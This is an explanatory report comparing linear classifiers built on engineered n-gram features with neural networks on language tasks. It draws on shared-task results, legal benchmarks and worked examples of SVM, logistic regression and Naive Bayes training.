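# Linear classifiers with engineered features against neural networks in language tasks

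## What is being compared

Text classification means sorting pieces of text into a fixed set of categories, such as spam and not spam. Programs that do this, called classifiers, are built in two broad ways. A person can choose what the program measures in the text and let a simple formula weigh the measurements, or a neural network can learn from examples what to measure. *SemEval-2016 Task 6* (Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2016) describes a contest in which programs had to tell whether a tweet's author was for or against a given target. None of the 19 teams beat the organisers' own support vector machine, which used short sequences of words and characters. Most people now expect neural networks to win, and several of the teams had used them. When does the simpler kind of system match or beat a neural network, and what can we conclude when it does?

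A support vector machine (SVM) is usually a linear classifier, which multiplies each measurement by a learned weight, adds up the products and decides by the total. The organisers' SVM was linear (Mohammad et al., 2016, *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*).

### Two pipelines, one sentence

A human reader can tell from the one-line film review "Hokey, but I loved the cast" that the writer liked the film, at least on balance.

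For the first kind of system, someone has to decide what to count. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, a chapter of a widely used textbook, propose six measurements for reviews: how many words appear on a list of positive words, how many appear on a list of negative ones, whether "no" occurs, how many first- and second-person pronouns there are, whether there is an exclamation mark, and the natural logarithm of the length. For illustration they give these features the weights 2.5, −5.0, −1.2, 0.5, 2.0 and 0.7, and add a constant of 0.1. The little review has one positive word, one negative word, one pronoun and eight words and punctuation marks (logarithm 2.08). Its total is therefore

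z = 2.5·1 − 5.0·1 − 1.2·0 + 0.5·1 + 2.0·0 + 0.7·2.08 + 0.1 = −0.44

Logistic regression, the linear classifier in the example, converts the total, z, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The result is a 0.39 probability that the review is positive, so the classifier wrongly classifies the review as negative.

The mistake happens because none of the six features captures how "but" discounts whatever came before it. A designer who noticed this could add a feature for "positive word after *but*", retrain the classifier, and probably fix it. This is feature engineering, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as a mixture of linguistic intuition and studying the errors of an early version. In practice, designers usually write a template, such as "every run of one to three words", and let the computer generate the features from it. Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev (2026), in *Bug Severity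 Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs*, gave their simpler classifiers 20,000 features of this sort. An "engineered" feature can be a subtle grammatical relation, but very often it is just a word or a short phrase.

A neural network starts from the words themselves. *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (Collobert, Weston and colleagues, 2011) describes a program that looks up each word in a table and replaces it with 50 numbers, which are random at first. The program then applies the same layer of weights to each small window of words, such as "but I loved", to produce 300 new numbers. For each of the 300, it keeps only the highest value found anywhere in the sentence. Further layers turn the result into a score for each category. Training compares the scores with the right answer and works backwards through the layers, adjusting every weight and the word table. If the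 right answer depends on "but" in enough of the labelled reviews, some of the 300 numbers may come to respond to it, even though nobody designed a feature for it.

Both pipelines end in a weighted sum. Jurafsky and Martin describe a neural network as logistic regression classifiers stacked on top of one another. Stacking helps only if there is a non-linear function between the layers, which bends or clips the numbers passing through. Collobert and colleagues point out that without this function, the network is a simple linear model.

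"Linear" and "engineered" are separate properties. *Language Models for Text Classification* (2024) classes the program fastText as a linear method, although fastText averages learned word vectors. A neural network can also take hand-made features as input.

### The networks

The sliding-window design above is a convolutional network. A recurrent network instead processes a sentence one word at a time, updating a running summary. The entries in the 2016 contest included both kinds.

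A pretrained model has been trained on large amounts of text before it is applied to a specific task. BERT, the best-known example in this literature, was trained to guess masked words from the context on both sides, as Jurafsky and Martin explain in *Speech and Language Processing*. To adapt the model to a task, a user adds a small classifier on top and continues training on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning.

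Large language models learn by predicting the next word, and a user can ask one for a label without giving it any labelled examples, which is called zero-shot use. Zero-shot use and fine-tuning can give very different results. Kanatov and colleagues had two open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, sort software bug reports into four levels of severity. Zero-shot, the models scored 0.305 and 0.321 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below all six classifiers that used weighted word counts (0.430 to 0.489; not all six were linear). Fine-tuned, they scored 0.526 and 0.485. The two set-ups differed in more than the training, so fine-tuning may not explain all of the improvement, and both models are small by the standards of 2026.

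### Precision, recall and F1

Those are macro-F1 scores, as are many of the scores later in this report. Suppose a program sorts 367 emails into three classes with these results (counts from Jurafsky and Martin).

| Class | Truly in class | Program's guesses | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 16 | 19 | 8 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Normal | 100 | 115 | 60 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
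| Spam | 251 | 233 | 200 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Precision is the share of the program's guesses that are right, here 8 of the 19 emails it marked urgent. Recall is the share of the real cases that it found, here 8 of the 16 urgent emails. F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), a kind of average that stays close to the lower figure, so high precision cannot make up for very low recall.

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three F1 scores, 0.61. Micro-F1 is calculated from all the decisions pooled together, and is 0.73. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) proves that micro-F1 equals accuracy when every text gets exactly one label. The difference between the two averages matters because a program that marked every email as spam would have a micro-F1 of 0.68 but a macro-F1 of only 0.27.

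Opitz also warns that two formulas are called macro-F1. The alternative averages precision and recall across classes, then combines the averages. The two formulas give nearly the same score for these emails (0.616 against 0.614), but they can differ by as much as 0.5.

Whether a linear classifier seems to keep up with a neural network can depend on how scores are averaged. In *Linear Classifier*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) revisited LexGLUE, a set of legal classification tasks that Ilias Chalkidis and colleagues published in 2022. On EUR-LEX, a collection of European Union laws, a linear SVM trailed BERT by 0.1 points in micro-F1 (71.3 to 71.4) but by 5.8 points in macro-F1 (51.4 to 57.2).

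### What "structured" means

Discussions of linear classifiers often mention "structured tasks", and the phrase has two meanings.

The systems being compared can differ in how they choose their output. In chunking, a program divides a sentence into phrases by tagging each word. In "the cast", the first word gets a tag for the beginning of a noun phrase and the second gets a tag for its end. A program that tags each word separately ignores the fact that a phrase that begins must also end. Collobert and colleagues trained the same network once word by word and once with an added score for each step from one tag to the next, so that training favoured sensible sequences. On labelling semantic roles (roughly, who did what to whom), the sequence version raised F1 from 55.40 to 70.99. On tagging parts of speech, where neighbouring tags constrain each other less tightly, accuracy rose only from 96.31%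 to 96.37%.

A task can also be called structured because its input has parts with fixed roles, such as a question and its candidate answers. The stance contest is structured in this sense, because each item pairs a tweet with a target. One tweet praises Jeb Bush as the only sane Republican candidate, and the program must work out the writer's view of Donald Trump, whom the tweet never names. The organisers trained a separate SVM classifier for each of the five targets, so each one classified tweets without modelling how the tweet relates to the target.

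Many of the best-known cases of linear classifiers beating neural networks come from ordinary text classification, where the input is one document and the output is one or a few labels. These results are not evidence that linear classifiers are especially good at handling structure.

### From designed features to prompts

In 2011, Collobert and colleagues observed that the overwhelming majority of the best systems on standard language tasks were linear models with engineered features, and that people had designed more features for harder tasks. They objected that researchers learn little about language in general from such features, since they have to design new ones for each new task. They proposed instead a single neural network design that learned its own features for four tagging tasks.

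The attempt is worth following row by row. The figures are accuracy for parts of speech and F1 for the rest.

| System | Parts of speech | Chunking | Names | Semantic roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best comparable feature-based system | 97.24 | 94.29 | 89.31 | 77.92 |
| Network, labelled data only | 96.37 | 90.33 | 81.47 | 70.99 |
| With word vectors from unlabelled text | 97.20 | 93.63 | 88.67 | 74.15 |
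| With a few engineered features as well | 97.29 | 94.32 | 89.59 | 75.49 |

When trained only on labelled data, the network scored below the feature-based systems on every task. Most words are rare, and a few hundred thousand labelled words gave it too little to learn from. So the researchers spent about seven weeks training networks on some 852 million words of unlabelled text, teaching them to score real phrases above ones with a word swapped out. They then used the resulting word vectors as the starting point for the taggers, which closed most of the gap. Adding engineered features (word endings, a list of 8,000 names and part-of-speech tags) put the network ahead on three of the tasks. The "almost" in the paper's title refers to some light preprocessing of the words, not to these features. The feature-based system stayed ahead on semantic roles. It drew on six grammatical analyses of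 every sentence, which made it much slower, taking 6,253 seconds to process the test set while the network took 51.

Collobert and colleagues also ran a version of their network without the non-linear steps, keeping the word vectors fixed in both versions. The chunking score fell from 94.45 to 93.51. The score for semantic role labelling fell from 72.24 to 59.11, partly because the linear version took only a window of words as input, not the whole sentence. The size of the drop evidently depends a great deal on the task.

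Pretraining on unlabelled text had been a useful supplement, but from 2018 BERT and related models made it the normal starting point. They pretrained the whole network, whereas Collobert and colleagues had carried over only the word vectors. Prompted language models then removed the need for labelled examples, at least in principle. The contents page of Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) reflects these changes. The first volume is now called "Large Language Models" and still includes logistic regression, as chapter 4, while recurrent networks are in the second volume.

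### Three claims that people run together

People tend to draw three conclusions from a result like that of the stance contest: that a linear model can beat a neural network on a given dataset, that it does so under conditions one can state in advance, or that its win shows the comparison was badly made. Each conclusion needs different evidence, and the legal tasks that Lin and colleagues re-examined bear on all three.

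A linear model can beat neural networks on a language task. On SCOTUS, a set of US Supreme Court opinions, the linear SVM reached a micro-F1 of 78.2, compared with 68.3 for BERT and 76.6 for the best of the seven pretrained models, one trained on case law. This result doesn't predict which model will win on another dataset, and even within one dataset the outcome can depend on which neural network is compared. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) compared six models. BERT beat the SVM by 89.33 to 86.95 in F1, while RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, scored just below the SVM at 86.51.

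Lin and colleagues tentatively suggest that linear methods do well when documents are not short, because word counts then carry enough information. The results on SCOTUS, which has long documents, are consistent with this. The two sets of cases from the European Court of Human Rights also have long documents, but BERT beat the linear model on both, by 71.2 to 64.5 and 79.7 to 74.6. Length may well help linear methods, but it is not enough on its own. Lin and colleagues concede that there is still no simple measure for choosing between the methods in advance.

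Showing that a comparison was badly made requires rerunning the losing system properly. Lin and colleagues did this with their own results. When they ran BERT on the first of the human rights sets in the obvious way, it scored 61.9 and lost to a plain linear SVM, which scored 64.0. By default, BERT reads only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a document. When they split each document into segments and combined the outputs, as Chalkidis and colleagues had done, they could reproduce the higher published scores, and the SVM no longer won. *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?* (2022) found that published BERT baselines are often undertuned, so this kind of accident is not rare.

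The same explanation does not account for the SCOTUS result, because Chalkidis and colleagues had already split those documents into segments when BERT lost by ten points. Some other fault in the set-up might explain the gap, but until someone finds one, the result counts as a real win for the linear model. The linear model's short-lived win on the human rights cases is evidence only about how people run BERT.

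## How a linear classifier with engineered features works

The SVM that Lin and colleagues trained on the Supreme Court opinions has about 1.6 million weights, one for each combination of 126,406 words and 13 labels, while BERT has 110 million. Applying the SVM takes the same steps as in the film-review example, but with a separate total for each label.

### From text to numbers

Most engineered features in this literature are n-grams. A word n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so "Hokey, but I loved the cast" contains the unigrams "loved" and "cast" and the bigrams "I loved" and "the cast". Before training, a program lists every n-gram in the training texts and gives each one a fixed place in a long row of numbers, called a vector. For each text, it fills in how often each n-gram occurs, or 1 for present and 0 for absent. Nearly every place holds a zero. An n-gram that never occurred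 in the training texts has no place, so the classifier ignores it.

Character n-grams are runs of letters, useful when the clue is smaller than a word. Croatian and Serbian are mutually intelligible, and *OpenLID-v3* (2026) names the spelling of an old Slavic vowel, *jat*, as the most notable difference within their group of languages. According to *CLASSLA-Stanza* (2023), Croatian almost always has "ije" or "je" for this vowel, while Serbian usually has "e". "Milk" is *mlijeko* in Croatian and usually *mleko* in Serbian. The three-letter runs in *mlijeko* are mli, lij, ije, jek and eko, and those in *mleko* are mle, lek and eko. A weight on "ije" also applies to *dijete* (child), even if that word never appeared in training. In *Discriminating similar languages* (2016), Çöltekin and Rama used every run of one to seven characters for a 2016 contest on telling similar languages apart.

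Skip n-grams leave out words in the middle of a phrase. *Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks to Traditional Models for Slot Filling* (Adel, Roth and Schütze, 2016) uses them to help recognise sentences stating that a person founded a company. The phrase "founder and director of" doesn't contain the bigram "founder of", but a skip 4-gram recovers it by keeping the two outer words and dropping the two between them.

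Raw counts give too much influence to words like "the". The usual remedy is TF-IDF, short for term frequency times inverse document frequency:

TF-IDF(t, d) = tf(t, d) · log(N / df(t))

Here tf(t, d) is the number of times term t occurs in document d, N is the number of documents in the collection, and df(t) is the number of documents that contain t. Suppose a collection has 10,000 documents, of which 10 contain *mlijeko* and 9,000 contain *i* ("and"). With natural logarithms, one occurrence of *mlijeko* counts for 6.91 and one occurrence of *i* for 0.11. Software often uses a slightly different formula. By default, *TfidfTransformer* in the Python library scikit-learn adds 1 to both N and df(t), then adds 1 to the logarithm so that a word found in every document keeps some weight.

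Many systems also replace tf with 1 + log(tf), so that a tenth occurrence adds much less than the first. Rennie, Shih and colleagues (2003) justify such dampening in *Tackling the Poor Assumptions of Naive Bayes Text Classifiers* by showing that words come in bursts, so a repeated word is weaker evidence than its count suggests. The chance of an average word occurring nine times in one document was about 10⁻⁴ in real text, but would be around 10⁻²¹ if writers drew each word independently. Finally, programs usually divide the whole vector by its length so that long documents don't get larger scores just for being long.

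### From numbers to a score

A linear classifier computes a score, w·x + b, where x holds the feature values, w the weights and b a constant. For example, one can label short texts as Croatian or Serbian, with a positive score meaning Croatian. Its features are the three-letter sequences within words, each set to 1 if present. "Coffee and milk" is *kava i mlijeko* in Croatian and usually *kafa i mleko* in Serbian, but standard Serbian also accepts the longer spelling *mlijeko*, so *kafa i mlijeko* can be Serbian.

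Suppose someone sets the weights by hand, with b = 0:

- 0.2 each for kav and ava, and −0.2 each for kaf and afa
- 0.3 each for mli, lij, ije and jek, and −0.2 each for mle and lek
- 0 for eko, which all three texts contain

The first text scores 2 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.3 = 1.6. The other scores follow in the same way.

| Text | True language | Score | Hinge loss | Squared hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
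| kava i mlijeko | Croatian (+1) | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| kafa i mleko | Serbian (−1) | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| kafa i mlijeko | Serbian (−1) | 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.24 | 1.17 |

A loss measures how bad a score is, given the right answer. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y·score), where y is the correct label, +1 or −1. It is zero only if the score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1. The second text's score is on the correct side but too close to zero, so its loss is small. The third text's score is on the wrong side, so its loss is larger.

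### How training chooses the weights

An SVM's training program looks for the weights that minimise

½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

The first term is half the sum of the squared weights, and the second is C times the total hinge loss over the training texts. *LIBLINEAR* (Fan, Chang and colleagues, 2008) describes the software that most of these studies use to solve this problem. The software leaves out the constant b by default, because it makes little difference when there are many features.

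Penalising large weights gives an SVM its wide margin. A text with a score of exactly 1 lies at a distance of 1/‖w‖ from the boundary between the classes. If every text must score at least 1 on its own side, the smallest weights that meet this condition give the widest margin.

For the hand-set weights, the squares add up to 0.60 and the hinge losses to 2.0, so with C = 1 the objective is 0.30 + 2.0 = 2.3. The best possible weights, which lower it to 0.5, are 0.5 for kav and ava, −0.5 for kaf and afa, and zero for everything else. The three texts then score 1, −1 and −1, with no hinge loss. The spelling of "milk" gets no weight because the third text has the Croatian-looking spelling but a Serbian label. In a realistic collection, where most Serbian texts have *mleko*, the spelling would get some weight back.

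Removing the second text from this training set would not change the best weights. The first and third texts determine those weights, and texts that do this are the "support vectors" in the method's name.

C sets how heavily training penalises errors relative to large weights. With C = 0.1, the best weights in the example shrink to 0.1 for kav and ava, −0.2 for kaf and afa, and −0.1 for mle, lek and eko. All three texts are still on the correct side, but they score only 0.1, −0.7 and −0.5. The total hinge loss is now 1.7, and reducing it would add more to the penalty for large weights than it would remove from the penalty for errors. With a high C, the classifier fits the training texts more closely, including mislabelled and untypical ones, while with a low C it relies on patterns that many texts share.

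Logistic regression keeps the same penalty on the weights but replaces the hinge loss with log(1 + e^(−y·score)). This loss shrinks as the score improves but never reaches zero, so every text has some influence on the weights. The choice between the two losses matters little. *Baselines and Bigrams* (Wang and Manning, 2012) got similar results from both, while Çöltekin and Rama found the SVM always slightly better.

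Values of C are hard to compare between papers. Wang and Manning square the hinge loss and leave out the ½, so their C of 0.1 corresponds to 0.05 in a formula with the ½. The scale of the features also matters, but only because training penalizes large weights. A feature multiplied by ten needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect, so using it incurs a smaller penalty. TF-IDF affects a linear classifier in this way, by scaling up rare words relative to common ones before training starts.

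### Why training gives the same answer every time

The objective is convex, or bowl-shaped, so training can't get stuck on weights that are only locally best, and the penalty on the weights ensures that a single set of weights is best overall. Two people who train an SVM on the same features with the same C should therefore get the same classifier, up to small numerical differences. Neural network training starts from random numbers and can end with different weights, which is why Lin and colleagues ran every BERT experiment five times and averaged the results. An unlucky choice of training texts can still produce a poor SVM.

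Training is also fast. Fan and colleagues report that training on more than 600,000 news stories took several seconds, while a general SVM program that also handles non-linear versions would take several hours. Training on another set, with more than a million features, took under a second, not counting time spent reading and writing files.

A network's developers usually hold back some labelled texts, called a validation set, to decide when to stop training. A linear classifier does not need a validation set for this, so Lin and colleagues trained their SVMs on those texts as well. This is normal practice, but it gave the SVMs more labelled training data than the networks had.

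### Many classes and rare labels

An SVM separates two classes. The most common way to handle more than two is one-vs-rest, which trains a classifier for each label to separate the texts that have it from all the others. If each text has exactly one label, the program assigns the label with the highest score. If a text can have several, it assigns every label with a positive score. Çöltekin and Rama instead used one-vs-one, which trains a classifier for each pair of classes, or 66 classifiers for their 12 language varieties. Fan and colleagues' software can also train on all the classes together, requiring the correct class to score at least 1 higher than each of the others. The structured hinge loss extends this idea to outputs with several linked parts.

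One-vs-rest works poorly for rare labels. If 50 of 10,000 training texts have a label, the other 9,950 account for most of the total loss, and the solution with the lowest loss may be to give nearly every text a negative score. Lin and colleagues describe two corrections.

The first, thresholding, adds a number Δ to the label's score after training. Suppose three texts have the label and score 0.3, −0.2 and −0.4, while the two highest-scoring texts without it score −0.3 and −0.7. With the usual cut-off at zero, the classifier assigns the label only to the text that scores 0.3, for an F1 of 0.50. With Δ = 0.45, it assigns the label correctly to all three and wrongly to one other, and F1 rises to 0.86. The program chooses Δ by cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the labelled data and testing different values on the rest.

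The second correction, cost-sensitive training, changes the weights. It multiplies the loss on each text that has the label by a factor, so that missing one counts as much as, say, ten false alarms. Cross-validation again determines the factor. On the legal tasks, both corrections raised most of the SVM's scores.

Lin and colleagues argue that such corrections do not carry over easily to neural networks, because a network learns all its labels together while one-vs-rest treats each label as a separate problem. This argument is more convincing for reweighting than for thresholds. Reweighting one label can disturb the others through the layers they share, but a threshold can be applied to the outputs of any network after training. A macro-F1 comparison that adjusts thresholds for only one of the models therefore partly measures the effect of that adjustment.

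### Naive Bayes and NBSVM

Naive Bayes is an older way to choose the weights, and it needs nothing but counting. It treats a text as a series of independent draws from a bag of words, with a different bag for each class. If θ₊ᵢ is the share of word i in the positive bag and fᵢ is the number of times it occurs in the text, the probability of the text under the positive class is proportional to the product of all the θ₊ᵢ, each raised to the power fᵢ. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Subtracting the same sum for the negative class gives

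score = b + Σ fᵢ · log(θ₊ᵢ / θ₋ᵢ)

This is a weighted sum of word counts, so Naive Bayes is a linear classifier. Rennie and colleagues point out that the linear SVM and logistic regression use a formula of the same form, and they attribute Naive Bayes's relatively poor results to how it chooses the weights.

Each weight is a log-count ratio. Wang and Manning add a small constant (1 in their experiments) to the count of every feature in each class, divide by the class total, and take the logarithm of the ratio between the two classes. If "loved" makes up 40 of every 10,000 words in positive reviews and 10 of every 10,000 in negative ones, its weight is log 4, or 1.39. A word that is equally common in both has a weight of zero. The constant b is the logarithm of the number of positive training texts divided by the number of negative ones.

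The independence assumption causes errors when words tend to occur together. Rennie and colleagues imagine sorting documents about Boston from documents about San Francisco. "San" and "Francisco" nearly always occur together, but Naive Bayes counts them as two separate pieces of evidence. It therefore assigns a document that mentions Boston five times and San Francisco three times to the San Francisco class, by six to five. SVM training avoids this because it sets all the weights jointly and can give "San" and "Francisco" half the weight each.

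Rennie and colleagues kept Naive Bayes linear but corrected its weights, partly by estimating each class's weights from the texts outside that class. Accuracy on the Industry Sector collection rose from 58.2% to 88.9%. Tuning the smoothing constant alone achieved much of that gain, bringing ordinary Naive Bayes to about 85%, although tuning also improved the corrected version.

Wang and Manning combined the two methods in a classifier they call NBSVM. They record each n-gram as present or absent, multiply it by its log-count ratio, and train a linear SVM on the results. Since features with large values are cheap to use, this steers the SVM towards n-grams that already looked informative by counting. They then pull the learned weights part of the way back towards their average size:

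w′ = (1 − β)·w̄ + β·w

Here w̄ is the average absolute weight. With β = 1, the result is the SVM as trained. With β = 0, every feature gets the same weight, so features differ only in their log-count ratios, as in Naive Bayes. Wang and Manning used β = 0.25, which they describe as trusting Naive Bayes unless the SVM is very confident.

The table gives their accuracy in per cent with unigrams and bigrams, next to the best of the earlier results they list.

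| Dataset | Words per text | Naive Bayes | SVM | NBSVM | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases expressing opinions (MPQA) | 3 | 86.3 | 86.7 | 86.3 | 86.4 |
| Customer reviews (CR) | 20 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 81.8 | 81.4 |
| Sentences from film reviews (RT-s) | 21 | 79.0 | 77.7 | 79.4 | 77.7 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 86.59 | 89.16 | 91.22 | 89.23 |
| Full film reviews (RT-2k) | 787 | 85.85 | 87.40 | 89.45 | 90.20 |

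Two of these differences between NBSVM and earlier work are statistically significant by Wang and Manning's thresholds. On RT-s, NBSVM beat a recursive autoencoder, a neural network that merges word vectors step by step into a vector for the sentence. On IMDB, it beat a system that combined word counts with features from another kind of neural network. The other three results are best read as ties. The losing networks date from 2011 and 2012, long before BERT, so the table is evidence about the networks of that time.

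Wang and Manning conclude that Naive Bayes suits snippets and the SVM suits full reviews. Their results clearly support this for full reviews, but the pattern is weaker for short texts than they suggest, since the SVM with bigrams also beat Naive Bayes on MPQA and CR. NBSVM was never far from the best of the three, so it is a sensible baseline for someone who doesn't want to choose between the other two.

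### Why a straight boundary is often enough

With two features, a linear classifier draws a straight line between the classes, which may not separate real categories. Text has tens of thousands of features, which makes separation easier. If every training document contained one word found in no other document, a program could separate any two groups perfectly by giving each of those words a positive or negative weight. More generally, when there are at least as many features as documents and no document's vector is a weighted sum of the others, any labeling of the documents, even a random one, can be reproduced by some set of weights.

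Joachims (1998), in *Text Categorization with Support Vector Machines*, made the classic argument that SVMs suit text, partly because most text categories are linearly separable. He found that all 23 disease categories in Ohsumed, a set of medical abstracts, were separable. But he trained on 10,000 abstracts with 15,561 distinct terms, and separability follows almost automatically from having more terms than abstracts, so it doesn't show that the categories are simple.

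Joachims ranked the 9,962 terms in a collection of Reuters news stories by how informative each was about one category, company acquisitions, and trained a Naive Bayes classifier on only those ranked 4,001st or lower. It still did much better than chance. Useful information in text is spread thinly over thousands of words, and a weighted sum is well suited to combining many weak clues. The penalty on large weights guards against memorising the training texts by favouring boundaries with a wide margin. On new Ohsumed abstracts, Joachims's SVMs scored about 66 at the point where precision and recall are equal, compared with 59.1 for the best of the four older methods he tried. Not all of those SVMs were linear.

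### What the classifier cannot represent

A linear classifier with single words as features can't correctly label all four of the reviews "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad", however much training data it has. The first and last reviews are positive, and the other two are negative. The weight of "not" would have to be negative for "good" to score above zero and "not good" below it, but positive for "bad" to score below zero and "not bad" above it.

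Adding the bigrams "not good" and "not bad" as features solves the problem, which is probably why bigrams improved every sentiment result that Wang and Manning report. Their effect was mixed for sorting texts by topic, where single keywords are often enough. But in "not at all a good film", three words separate "not" from "good", so capturing the pair takes a 5-gram, which will hardly ever recur, or a skip n-gram. Longer n-grams also add many rare features, and adding trigrams made Wang and Manning's results slightly worse.

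This limit doesn't stop a linear classifier from combining clues that add up. Çöltekin and Rama hoped that neural networks would do better than linear models because neural networks can combine clues. They compared a sentence from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian. Bosnian shares *član* ("article") with Serbian and *sigurnost* ("security") with Croatian, so neither word identifies Bosnian by itself. But a linear classifier can identify it from the two words together. If each word has a weight of 1 for Bosnian and the constant is −1.5, the Bosnian sentence scores 0.5 and the other two score −0.5. Linear classifiers have difficulty when one word reverses the meaning of another, as "not" does.

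A linear classifier with word features also handles synonyms poorly. It treats "based" and "located" as unrelated because each word has its own place in the vector. If the training texts say only that companies are "based in" a city, the classifier learns nothing about "located in" unless its builder thinks to write a feature that covers both words. Adel and colleagues expected word vectors to help their neural network here, since words used in similar ways get similar vectors.

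### Kernels and boosted trees

Two other kinds of model use the same engineered features without being linear, and people often count their wins as wins for linear classifiers.

An SVM can use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two texts are. The score of a new text then depends on its similarity to the support vectors rather than on a single weight for each feature. A polynomial kernel of degree 2 has the same effect as adding a feature for every pair of existing features, so the SVM can learn that "not" and "good" together suggest a negative opinion. Ten thousand features make nearly 50 million pairs, and the kernel avoids listing them.

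Joachims's well-known results depend partly on non-linear kernels. On the Reuters stories, his linear SVM scored 84.2, compared with 86.2 for polynomial kernels and 86.5 for a radial basis function kernel, which measures similarity by distance. According to LIBLINEAR's documentation, document classification results can be much the same with or without a non-linear mapping. The gap of about two points on Reuters is small, but it is as large as many of the differences between linear models and neural networks in this literature.

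Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. A tree applies a series of tests, such as whether "not" occurs and, if so, whether "good" does, so it can represent how "not" reverses "good" without a hand-written feature for the pair. If boosted trees or a kernel SVM outperform a neural network, that is evidence for engineered features but not for linear classifiers.

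## Competitions where word and character counts beat neural networks

Much of the evidence for linear classifiers comes from shared tasks, competitions in which the organisers score every team's system on the same hidden test data. Entrants want to win, so a neural network that loses a shared task is less likely to have been built with little effort than one used as a baseline in a paper promoting a rival method. But teams often have only a few weeks, and some of the networks below were built hastily.

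### Telling similar languages apart

From 2014 to 2017, an annual contest tested how well programs could distinguish closely related languages and national varieties, such as Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, or the Spanish of Argentina, Mexico and Spain. The four winners, listed in Martinc and Pollak's *Combining n-grams and deep convolutional features for language variety classification* (2019), were all SVMs with n-gram features.

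The organisers of the 2016 contest supplied 18,000 short newspaper extracts in each of 12 language varieties for training and kept another 1,000 of each for testing. The extracts averaged about 35 words. Çöltekin and Rama came first of 17 teams with a linear SVM that was 89.38% accurate. They had built it as a baseline for the neural networks they planned to enter, but their best network reached only 86.42%. The SVM rarely confused one group of languages with another. Of the 1,000 Bosnian extracts, for example, it labelled 774 correctly and 223 as Croatian or Serbian.

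The losing network simply averaged learned vectors for the characters and words in a text, then classified the text from the averages. Averaging discards order, so the network could represent a run of letters such as "ije" only as part of a whole word from the training data. Çöltekin and Rama also tried convolutional and recurrent layers, which keep the order, but these did worse than averaging.

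In the second part of the contest, systems trained on newspapers were tested on tweets in five of the varieties. The SVM scored 86.2% and 82.2% on two sets of tweets, placing fifth on both, while the network fell to 60.2% and 70.2%. Çöltekin and Rama suspect that the network had adapted too closely to newspaper prose. Their SVM did less well on transcripts of spoken Arabic dialects, where it placed ninth of 18 with 47.5%, and the best system scored 51%.

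*N-gram and Neural Language Models for Discriminating Similar Languages* (Cianflone and Kosseim, 2017) reports a much wider gap between two kinds of system entered in the same 2016 contest. The neural network passed the first 256 characters of each text through three convolutional layers and a recurrent one, and scored 78.45%. The other system counted how often each seven-character sequence occurred in each variety, and used the counts to estimate which variety was most likely to have produced a new text. It scored 88.45% and came seventh. This system is a probability model, not an SVM, but it is linear, like Naive Bayes.

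The ten-point difference is large and probably not typical even of these two systems. On the texts that Cianflone and Kosseim used during development, the network averaged 82% and the seven-character model 84.2%. On the test set, the network scored nearly four points lower and the seven-character model four points higher. Their paper gives no reason for either change, and Çöltekin and Rama's SVM scored about the same on both sets of texts, so the test set was not simply easier. Cianflone and Kosseim had registered late, spent three person-weeks in total, and tuned the network very little.

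The 2017 contest covered 14 varieties, again with short newspaper texts. Medvedeva, Kroon and Plank (2017), in *When Sparse Traditional Models Outperform Dense Neural Networks*, came second with a system of two linear SVM stages. The first stage identified the language group from runs of one to six characters, and the second, which also used single words and word pairs, identified the variety within that group. The system scored 92.54%, compared with 89.97% for their neural network.

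Medvedeva and colleagues' network averaged vectors for runs of one to five characters, so it had access to letter sequences, but it still lost by 2.6 points. A lack of letter sequences therefore can't be the whole reason Çöltekin and Rama's network lost the year before. Networks that only average their input vectors are, like fastText, nearly linear. Both teams chose this design because their recurrent networks did worse. So these comparisons are partly between two ways of training nearly linear models, and the one that gave each n-gram its own weight did better.

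In 2019, a hybrid neural network built by Martinc and Pollak finally outscored the 2017 winner, an SVM. Its convolutional layers processed the characters in order, while a TF-IDF table of character n-grams went straight to the final layers. The hybrid's F1 score (averaged over classes in proportion to their size) was 93.10, compared with 92.71 for the SVM. That is about 50 more correct answers on 14,000 texts, and Martinc and Pollak could search for good settings without a contest deadline.

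On a smaller collection of Swiss German dialects from a 2018 contest, the hybrid scored 62.8 in macro-F1. An SVM and a recurrent network were nearly tied, at 64.6 and 64.5. The winner, a probability model based on runs of four characters, scored 68.6.

The n-grams capture names as well as spelling and vocabulary. A text that mentions Zagreb is probably Croatian, whatever its grammar. Martinc and Pollak went through 405 Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian texts that the hybrid had misclassified, and 70 of them contained a name from a country other than the text's own. If the classifiers relied mainly on names, the contests would be a poor test of how well they tell languages apart. Cianflone and Kosseim describe how the organisers of the 2015 contest checked this with a second version of the texts, in which placeholders replaced the names. Accuracy dropped by only one or two percentage points for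 every system, so most of the signal must come from the language itself.

### Stance in tweets

In the 2016 stance contest described at the start, the organisers' SVM used runs of one to three words and of two to five characters as features. Mohammad and colleagues provided only 2,914 labelled training tweets, between 395 and 689 for each of the five targets, and tested the systems on 1,249 more. The official score was the average of the F1 scores for "in favour" and "against", with the tweets for all five targets pooled.

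The SVM scored 68.98. The best of the 19 teams, MITRE, scored 67.82 with two recurrent networks. MITRE trained the first to predict hashtags in a very large collection of unlabelled tweets, then used it as the starting point for the second, which learned from the labelled tweets.

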